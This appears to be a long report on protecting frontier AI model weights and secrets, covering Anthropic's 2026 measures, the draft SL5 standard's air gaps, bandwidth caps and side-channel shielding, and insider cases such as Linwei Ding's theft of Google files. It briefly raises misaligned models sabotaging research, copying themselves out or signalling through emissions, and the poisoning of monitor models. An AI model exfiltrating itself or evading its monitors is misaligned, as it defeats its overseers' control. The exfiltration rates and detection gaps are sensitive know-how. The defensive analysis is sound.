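Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which is stricter than the 2025 bandwidth limits.

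*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security specialists, notes that Anthropic left nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope and said that no leading AI developer could currently stop them. The company listed ten main controls for its weights, including egress limits, but withheld its caveats on six of them. Outsiders can't tell which six, so they can't determine from the document whether the egress limits have important gaps.

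Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defenses. Stealing weights is also becoming more attractive as companies make it harder to copy a model by training another model on its answers.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's safety policy, argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic has promised to resist corporate espionage teams. According to the essay, these include teams at the cloud companies, which Anthropic probably couldn't stop. In its 2025 document, Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and protection against insiders. These controls address the threat of a dishonest technician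 better than that of a dishonest cloud company. Confidential computing doesn't rule out this second threat either, since the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks both worked for someone with physical access to the server.

Anthropic went further in November 2026, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. It built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, although chief executive Dario Amodei said AI tools were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

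On December 4, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's Level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

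Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reports. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

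The public accounts of the "at or slightly below" Level 3 rating don't identify which controls the companies lacked. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's published standard, which excludes some of the insiders Level 3 is supposed to stop. It also suggests that progress has been slower than RAND thought feasible. Two and a half years after RAND recommended its seven measures, two of the richest companies in the field apparently had not fully reached a level meant to stop criminals and insiders.

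One reason is the potential delay to research. Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If they all faced the same requirement, a company would at least not fall behind its competitors by accepting those delays.

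### No confirmed theft so far

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found no confirmed theft of the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and none has been confirmed since. Earlier leaks were different. In the best-known case, the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta had given them to outside researchers.

Some incidents in 2026 could be confused with weight theft. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used its models for work nobody had assigned them. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it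 and that nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the model only while the key worked, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept using it indefinitely.

The December reports about the companies' ratings don't describe a theft either. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the *Financial Times* had no evidence of Chinese hackers stealing either company's models. Amodei also said that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, caused Anthropic's delay in training.

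This record is weak evidence that the defenses work. A state that stole a model would have good reason to run it secretly, and a company may not notice a slow transfer hidden in ordinary answers, or might keep the theft secret if it did. To learn more, a company could hire a team to smuggle out a harmless file as large as its weights, without warning the staff who monitor the network. If the team gets the whole file out, the company knows its limits are too loose. If the staff catch the team on the ninth day, the company has a first real observation to compare with the 1 percent a day in the example above.

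## Building for attack by a state: the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that started in March 2025, is planning a defense against a leading state's top-priority operations, which is Level 5 on RAND's scale. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four colleagues, is dated March 2026. About 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators took part in the work.

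The group wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would prepare the buildings and chips in advance, but its staff wouldn't have to work under the full restrictions until the switch.

### The attacker and the prize

The task force plans for RAND's top class of operation, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the access its agencies have built up over decades. Such an attacker can bribe a technician, alter a chip before delivery and tap a cable, all in the same operation.

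The task force's main intended user is a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Those models would be worth more in the company's own laboratories than as a product. In 2024 RAND assumed that leading models have to be online for customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them. If only the company's own staff and programs use a model, the company can cut it off from the internet completely.

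The task force wants to protect the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them and the answers that come out. It also treats the models as possible insider threats, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Version 0.1 of the standard contains no measures specific to that danger.

The draft starts with the controls that take years to build, because a company can't easily add a metal shield to a finished building, and can't add a hardware feature to a chip after its design has gone to the factory. For most other controls, the task force plans to build on existing US government requirements for sensitive systems.

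IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that drew on 21 experts, recommends the opposite order, with a standard that begins with today's best practices and works up to defenses against states. A company could do both at once, since the people who build the data center aren't the ones who install updates.

### From the building to the chip

The outer layer is a building based on the rules US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where staff read secret material. The protected areas, which the task force calls Red Zones, have walls, floors and ceilings that form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Phones, cameras, microphones and all wireless devices stay outside. Two people must always be present, and the most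 heavily vetted staff must escort visitors at all times.

The Red Zones contain an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers and offices, for example in San Francisco, if they meet the same building rules. Researchers do most of their work on this network. Data from outside first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags.

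The protected weights are in smaller areas of the network called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and contains only the software it needs to train, run or study the model. No enclave may connect directly to another.

A hardware device at the enclave's edge limits how much data can leave per second. The limit holds even if an intruder has taken over the software inside and nobody has noticed. The task force sets no figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. For a two-terabyte model that a thief can compress 16-fold, a cap of about 32 kilobits a second would make the theft take a year. That is roughly 4,000 characters of text a second for all the model's users combined.

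To save bandwidth, the task force suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or having the model send out only an experiment plan for weaker models to carry out. The bandwidth cap offers much less protection for training methods. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that a secret training method can be just a couple of lines of code.

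The accelerator, the innermost layer, must keep its own identity key, deny the host computer access to its memory, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. Even if all the code is signed, an attacker who controls the host could combine signed operations into a harmful sequence. For example, if one operation copies a block of memory and another sends out a result, running them in the wrong order could send out the model's weights.

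The task force suggests two remedies. The accelerator could check that operations run in an approved order, or engineers could merge many operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing.

Current accelerators don't meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's confidential computing, which the TEE.fail team defeated. Nvidia also doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more radical device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case and accept only a small set of commands.

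### Leaks through radio waves, power lines and sound

An air gap removes the network cable, but computers also give off signals. Whenever a circuit switches, its current changes, which produces radio waves. Their pattern depends partly on the data, so someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out what the machine is processing. A chip also draws more power when it works harder, and these variations travel along the power cable.

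Attackers can plant software that uses these effects to send data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives measured rates. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. In another, a program sent 1,000 bits a second through the power line by varying how hard the processor worked.

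At 100,000 bits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about five years to leak, or a little under four months if compressed 16-fold. A 256-bit encryption key is a much easier target because it would leak in a quarter of a second, even at the power line's rate.

Planted hardware could send data out much faster. In a laboratory, sound transducers sent 17 megabits a second through more than 6 centimeters of steel, fast enough to move the two-terabyte model in 11 days. Radio shielding doesn't stop sound, so the defender has to find such devices by inspection.

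The Shannon–Hartley theorem explains how shielding limits a radio leak. The highest possible rate is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the background noise. A metal enclosure reduces S. To keep a 1-gigahertz band below 1,000 bits a second, the signal that reaches the attacker has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

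The task force requires shielded racks, in addition to shielding around the Red Zone, for systems in a weight enclave that process protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Even a signal about 7,000 times stronger than the noise before it passed through the rack's shield would leak less than 1,000 bits a second. The racks also help if an AI model learns to send messages by varying its computer's emissions, a possibility the task force raises.

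Every door, pipe and cable is a potential gap in the shield. Filters on the power cables let ordinary mains current through and block higher frequencies, but MIRI found that commercial filters typically let through some frequencies in the kilohertz range.

Shielding is probably not the main expense. MIRI estimates that the materials for its defenses would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers. However, it designed them for inspectors checking whether a country is keeping an AI treaty, who need to catch only one violation and can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second. A company protecting its keys has to stop every theft and can't tolerate a leak that size.

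Few commercial data centers already have this kind of protection. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data center standards rarely recommend adequate emission controls for unclassified sites.

### Two encryptors on every link

The air-gapped network may connect several sites, so some of its traffic has to cross ground the company doesn't control. At each end of such a link, the task force requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. An attacker who finds a flaw in the second device gets only the first one's encrypted output. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two".

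Suppose each device has a 5 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 0.25 percent. But two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same code library, and a flaw there would make both devices exploitable. The rule also doesn't require the two devices to use different encryption methods. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, a company should check that its second device doesn't rely on the same mathematics as the first.

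The devices also have to stop all traffic if they fail, because a fault could otherwise send data out unencrypted. A broken encryptor would therefore cut the link, and the task force has not yet decided how to provide spares.

### Checking the hardware

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory may be able to bypass every other protection. The task force takes most of its countermeasures from NIST's supply chain guidance, and they start before the company buys anything. The company lists its suppliers, records what each one provides and how critical it is, and keeps assessing them against the same criteria. It buys from approved manufacturers, and from more than one where it can. Its contracts require suppliers to pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and it also looks into suppliers several steps further back in the supply chain.

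Chipmakers have to guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, and screen anyone with access to the designs. The company inspects critical parts when they arrive and periodically afterward, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests that can expose counterfeits and added components. Engineers also try to make a sample of the accelerators misbehave, for example by reading their memory from the host or loading unsigned firmware.

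MIRI gives a formula for how much such a sample can reveal. If a fraction p of the devices is altered and the company inspects n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the devices have been altered, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only one device in 10,000, the chance drops to 3 percent. Both figures assume that an inspector always recognizes an altered device, and MIRI is unsure whether the defender has the advantage even when inspectors take devices apart. Sampling is therefore a good defense when many devices in a batch have been altered, but it is unlikely to catch an attacker who needs only a few chips in the right place.

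The task force recommends custom development for critical parts that no outside supplier can make safely enough. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that this has a drawback for software, because a new internal tool has far fewer users to find its flaws than a popular public tool.

### Running new code on the protected weights

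Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some signal inside the model shows when it is about to give a false answer. Her program has to run the model on 10,000 questions and record its activations, the numbers it calculates along the way. Her office is connected to the air-gapped network. The task force doesn't estimate how long its procedures take, so the times in the table are invented.

| Step | What happens | Added working days |
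|---|---|---|
| Prototype | She tries the program on a less sensitive model outside the enclave, where unreviewed code may run in a confined environment | 0 |
| Screening | A public code library she needs goes through the staging area | 1 |
| Test and review | Reviewers test the final program and check whether it could leak weights | 2 |
| Approval and signing | Two people approve it, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian of the weights, and someone signs it | 0.5 |
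| Run | The signed program enters the enclave, and the accelerators check the signature before running it | 0 |
| Results | A small file of results leaves under the bandwidth limit | 0 |

The first run takes three and a half days longer than it would on an ordinary cluster. Then she finds a mistake. Staff may not write or edit code interactively inside an enclave, so she has to correct the program outside and send it through testing, approval and signing again, which takes another two and a half days. If the program needs four corrections, the security steps add 13.5 working days in total. On an ordinary cluster, she might make all four corrections in one afternoon.

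Getting the results out may be even harder. If each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens and one layer of the model produces 16,000 numbers per token, the activations from that layer alone fill 320 gigabytes. Sending them out at 32 kilobits a second would take two and a half years. She could ask to have them carried out on an encrypted drive. Or the program could calculate one score per question inside the enclave and send out only the 10,000 scores, which would take about ten seconds, but she would have to know in advance which score she needs. If the scores raise a new question about the activations, she has to write another program and get it approved.

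A company could reduce the delay by approving one flexible tool that lets researchers change certain settings. The more those settings can do, the more the reviewers have to check.

### The case for starting now

Supporters of an early start worry most about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, without a special effort, AI will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, leads the task force with Thiergart.

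In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report that defined the security levels, proposes a two-to-three-year US national program. He argues that companies will invest too little on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

White House offices would coordinate the program across several agencies. For example, the defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to harden and verify software, and the NSA would help companies search their software for weaknesses. Government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

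Nevo suggests three stages for the data centers. The government would first study whether existing sites could be converted and what a new one would need. It would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, as at the US Energy Department's national laboratories.

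Nevo says that developing these tools doesn't slow AI down, because nobody has to use them until the need arises. That is a good reason to fund research and pilots, but a weaker reason to build full-scale facilities, which have to be paid for even if the need never arises.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also calls for new construction with security built in from the start, because it considers the companies unable, for cultural and economic reasons, to adopt the security habits the technology demands.

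### What researchers would give up

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts delays like those in the researcher's example. Researchers would wait for approvals, share results with fewer colleagues and have less access to the newest models. The essay argues that safety research could suffer most, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available in many ways. It still argues that companies should accept these drawbacks if their technology could cause extreme harm.

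Thiergart made a similar point about classified work in her 2025 talk. She said that dividing up information as strictly as US government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that their engineers would refuse to move to remote sites. The draft reflects this by allowing protected offices in cities and quick experiments outside the enclaves. However, the company has to shield and guard each extra office.

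Training across several sites would also be difficult. Copies of a model at different sites may need to exchange hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds, but enclaves can't connect directly and their outgoing traffic is capped. The task force mentions the speculative alternative of carrying updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. A system that now exchanges updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one, and nobody has shown that a leading model can learn well that way. A company that can't get enough power for a large training job at one site would have to find another method or train a smaller model.

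The design also protects better against theft than against sabotage. The company can cap outgoing data, but training requires a great deal of incoming data. An attacker who can't steal the model might poison it, or poison a second model that the company uses to monitor the first. The task force says the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, but it still requires screening, along with research into better methods. The 250-document experiment shows that a small number of poisoned documents might be enough if they get past screening.

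### A smaller goal: running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that avoid most of these problems by only running finished models, not training them. The sites would use data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as intended. RAND says such sites could be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because the software is fixed and connections to the outside are limited.

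In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a similar design exercise. They treated the data center as a factory and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that tolerates delays. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

This is a real challenge to the task force's draft, which adds controls to a network where researchers still write and run new code. A simpler system leaves an attacker fewer ways in, as Thiergart herself has stressed. But a site with fixed software couldn't run the researcher's experiment, and would be of little use to a company whose models are doing AI research. It would suit an agency that needs one finished model to answer questions reliably for a year. Nevo's pilot sites would have a similar role,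 and could also take in a model found after training to need urgent protection.

### Government help and other open questions

The task force's three main open questions are whether a company can vet its own staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state even with several encryptors.

Government help would matter in other areas too. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors than the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get them. A US program for trusted chip manufacturing is generally limited to them as well. Thiergart said in 2025 that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would need industry and government to work together, although she considered the government's security clearances too slow for AI companies.

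Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own security chief or site security manager certifies its buildings. The task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside body could certify them instead, as in the government program and industry consortium RAND has outlined. So far the US government has produced NIST's voluntary draft, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes as a response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers.

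Several technical questions also affect what a company would have to build or buy:

- Will accelerators with the required features be available in time?
- How low should the bandwidth limit be?
- Does a weight enclave need its own racks, its own room or its own building?
- Do the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding?
- How should separate Red Zones divide up power, cooling and fire protection?

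According to MATS, a research training program, the task force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies. Measurements from a mock site could replace the invented times in the researcher's example and show how much bandwidth her colleagues need. Testing the site against a state-level attack would be much harder, because no commercial team can match an operation with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars.

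## Employees and contractors: the theft of Google's AI files

Security engineers call anyone who misuses access that an employer gave them an insider, including contractors and interns. Shielded rooms and air gaps don't stop insiders, because they are allowed in the building. The best-documented insider case in AI is probably that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged him with stealing files on how the company's AI data centers work. His trial in January 2026 showed how he copied them and why Google took 19 months to find out.

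### Nineteen months unnoticed

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its accelerators, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup looking for a chief technology officer. On May 21 he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google Drive folder. He continued until the following spring, taking 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages in total, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

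The trade secrets in the files covered Google's own accelerators (TPUs), its GPU machines, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They described how to build and run an AI data center. The charges did not involve model weights.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google had data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for signs that they are confidential. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying removed the signs this software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the internal folder a document came from, The Wire China reports.

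Limits on outgoing traffic would not have helped either. At a megabyte per page, which is a high estimate, 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, which a link of 1 megabit a second could carry in about 31 hours.

Google first questioned Ding on December 8, 2023, after he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the security team suspected he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. Ding told an investigator on a video call that he had no other job, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of Google's confidential information. The investigator, who didn't know about the earlier uploads, closed the case.

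During that call Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. On the same day an intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building in California, as she had on December 4 and 6. Google had an automatic alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", that was supposed to go off when an employee's badge and login were used in different places, but according to The Wire China, the company failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup, and that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring people to come back to the office.

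Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* places the download less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so he had already signed the statement.

Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a startup called Zhisuan. Google suspended his network access within about an hour but left his laptop working. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop, which Google locked half an hour later. The logs still contained a record of what he had uploaded. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

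### What could have caught him

| Step | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents on many chips and systems | Narrower access, renewed for each project | Engineers wait for permission and miss documents they didn't know would help |
| Uploading 129 files to a personal account | Block such uploads, or raise an alarm for large batches | Staff lose a convenience, and analysts check innocent uploads |
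| Having a colleague scan the badge | Compare badge records with the location of logins | False alarms, and a detailed record of everyone's movements |
| Signing a false statement about deletion | Search the employee's full upload history before closing a case | Some hours of an investigator's time |
| Resigning with the files already copied | Review past uploads when someone with sensitive access leaves, and lock the account and laptop together | Some hours for each departure, nearly all of them honest |

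Google already had some version of the first three controls. It limited sensitive documents to employees whose work related to them, but Ding was one of those employees. The fourth control seems to offer the most security for the effort. If the investigator had searched the logs on December 8, Google would have found the uploads three weeks earlier, before Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

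Monitoring is harder because of the volume of transfers. Google's security staff said at the trial that their software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If a rule flagged one in a thousand and each took ten minutes to check, Google would need 125 people working eight-hour days to check them all. A narrower rule, such as flagging anyone with access to restricted documents who sent more than 100 files to a personal account in one day, would have caught Ding on the first day. It would miss an engineer who knew the rule and sent 20 files a day, or who photographed the screen.

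An insider threat program is a team that combines such clues from the security, personnel and legal departments. Each clue about Ding had an innocent explanation by itself. The team could also check public sources outside the company. The day after the Beijing event, its organizer published a biography of Ding that mentioned his work at Google. A routine search in Chinese might have found the biography a month before the tip, though many employees would dislike having their employer search for information about them.

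### The verdict and the harm

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft and mentioned more than 500 files. By February 2025, prosecutors were alleging more than 1,000 files and had added charges of economic espionage, which require proof that the defendant knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, all the counts he faced.

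Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June but acquitted Ding of espionage in August. The evidence suggested that by late 2023, months after the uploads had ended, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in the judge's words quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding also has to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500.

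The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup program MiraclePlus and three related firms. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

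How much damage Ding did is unclear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the documents to anyone, and an expert for the defense thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. His lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct. The case is therefore much better evidence about how insiders escape notice than about how much harm their thefts do.

### Sabotage leaves different traces

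In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Media reports had said the interference affected more than 8,000 accelerators and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

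The owner may never notice a theft, because the original files stay in place, whereas sabotage eventually affects the results but can look like a programming mistake or a faulty chip. Software that inspects outgoing files can't detect sabotage, because nothing has to leave the network. The company needs to control who can change training code and data. It can require a second engineer to review each change. It can also keep every earlier version and restart training from a checkpoint saved before the damage. Reviews slow everyone down, especially in research, where people change code many times a day.

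A saboteur may also be a former worker. In a case unrelated to AI, a man who had worked for the US company Vituity used a privileged account that still worked after his employment ended in 2022. He overwrote real data for about 90 percent of the company's current and former employees, causing a loss of at least $400,930, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Closing his accounts on his last day would have cost the company almost nothing. The court sentenced him to 18 months, longer than Ding's sentence.

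### Hired under a false name

An attacker can also become an insider by applying for a job. North Korea places IT workers in remote positions at foreign companies under stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. KnowBe4, an American company that teaches security to other companies' staff, hired one in 2024. The applicant passed four video interviews, and the background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived, and KnowBe4 isolated it the same evening.

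Such workers often have the laptop sent to a helper in the United States, who keeps it running at home while they control it from abroad. A woman in Arizona ran one of these "laptop farms" for workers with jobs at more than 300 US companies, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Comparing the laptop's location with the address on file doesn't expose this trick, because the two match.

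AI has made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to pass interviews and then do the job, even though some could not write basic code without help.

The most reliable way to check a new remote employee is to meet them. A company can require new employees to collect their laptop in person and show identification, then look for remote-control software or devices on the machine. One trip per remote employee costs little compared with the price of a leading model. These checks don't help against a spy who applies under their real name.

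### Vetting tiers and the second person

The draft SL5 standard sorts people into five vetting tiers, with stricter checks for those whose work brings them closer to the protected weights. A company can then limit its slowest and most intrusive checks to a small group, such as the custodians who approve code for the weight enclaves.

Checks at hiring soon go out of date. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he first contacted a recruiter in China in August 2020, so even a thorough check at hiring might have found nothing. The draft standard also relies on monitoring people after they join.

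A two-person rule depends on the second person objecting when something is wrong. Ding's intern scanned his badge because he asked her to and because colleagues did it for each other all the time. Someone who approves a request from a boss, or the twentieth request of the day, may question it no more than she did. A company can make an objection more likely by choosing the second person at random from outside the requester's team and by occasionally submitting test requests that should be refused. Each approval takes a second employee's time, so it makes sense to reserve the rule for actions such as copying weights.

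### How far a private employer may go

US law limits how a company can vet its staff. Most private employers may not use lie detectors in hiring. They need an applicant's written permission before buying a background report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. They may not discriminate by national origin, and in most cases may not favor citizens over refugees or recent permanent residents. There are exceptions where a law or government contract requires a restriction, but a company that adopts a voluntary standard probably can't rely on them.

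A company also can't search intelligence agencies' files, the records that would help most against a foreign spy. *AI Security Priorities* therefore treats vetting people for access to sensitive AI as a joint job for government and industry. The experts behind that agenda did not rank such vetting among their top ten priorities.

Nationality is a poor guide to which employees might steal secrets, even though a government can put pressure on employees through relatives who live under its control. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A company with 1,000 such researchers that treated this group as suspects would watch about 380 people, nearly all of them innocent, and would overlook an American who had been bribed.

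The US government has made similar mistakes. Under its "China Initiative", which ended in 2022, it brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. In one, a judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu after finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA about research grants, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was strong, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports. Law360 also reports that he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

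Under a fairer policy, the company would ask everyone with the same access the same questions about second jobs, payments from abroad and attempts at pressure. Those questions also fit Ding's case better, since he was hiding two other employers. Employees are more likely to report a threat against their family if they expect help rather than dismissal. Heavy monitoring can destroy that trust. It may also drive away recruits who have other offers, and make staff afraid to raise safety concerns if they think the company is reading their messages to find leaks.

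### Knowledge in people's heads

In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell the startup's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that what he knew would no longer be confidential once he left the job. Under US law, however, a trade secret can remain protected even if someone has memorized it. Employees may take their general skills with them, but it is hard to distinguish those skills from trade secrets.

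The RAND study of algorithmic insights covers this kind of knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They list 44 attack routes in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Some people who leak mean no harm and just say too much at a conference.

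A company can keep every copy of its weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, chat messages, a slide and 50 people's memories at once. An attacker may need only to glance at a screen to steal it.

RAND's five levels of protection build on each other. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, an insider threat program and separated networks. A company could probably reach it without changing much about how it operates. The fourth and fifth can involve isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

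The main remedy at the higher levels is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people know a complete method. Suppose 100 researchers know all ten of a laboratory's secret methods, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking each year. The chance that at least one leaks is 63 percent, and any leaker could give away all ten methods. If the laboratory splits the researchers into ten equal groups that each know one method, the chance of some leak is still 63 percent, but the chance that any particular method leaks drops to about 10 percent.

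Among 100 people, the split cuts the number of pairs who can freely compare notes from 4,950 to 450. One group may spend weeks on an experiment that another has already seen fail, and nobody can see when methods from different groups would work well together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting this information to interfere with research more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions have to cover conversations and documents as well as servers.

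They leave it to each company to decide which insights are worth this. A sensible compromise would be to compartmentalize the few methods that give a large advantage and let researchers discuss the rest. The company could also let secrecy expire. At the rate RAND cites, a method that halves computing costs is worth about eight months of progress, so the company gains little by guarding it for years after competitors have caught up.

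### Agents as insiders

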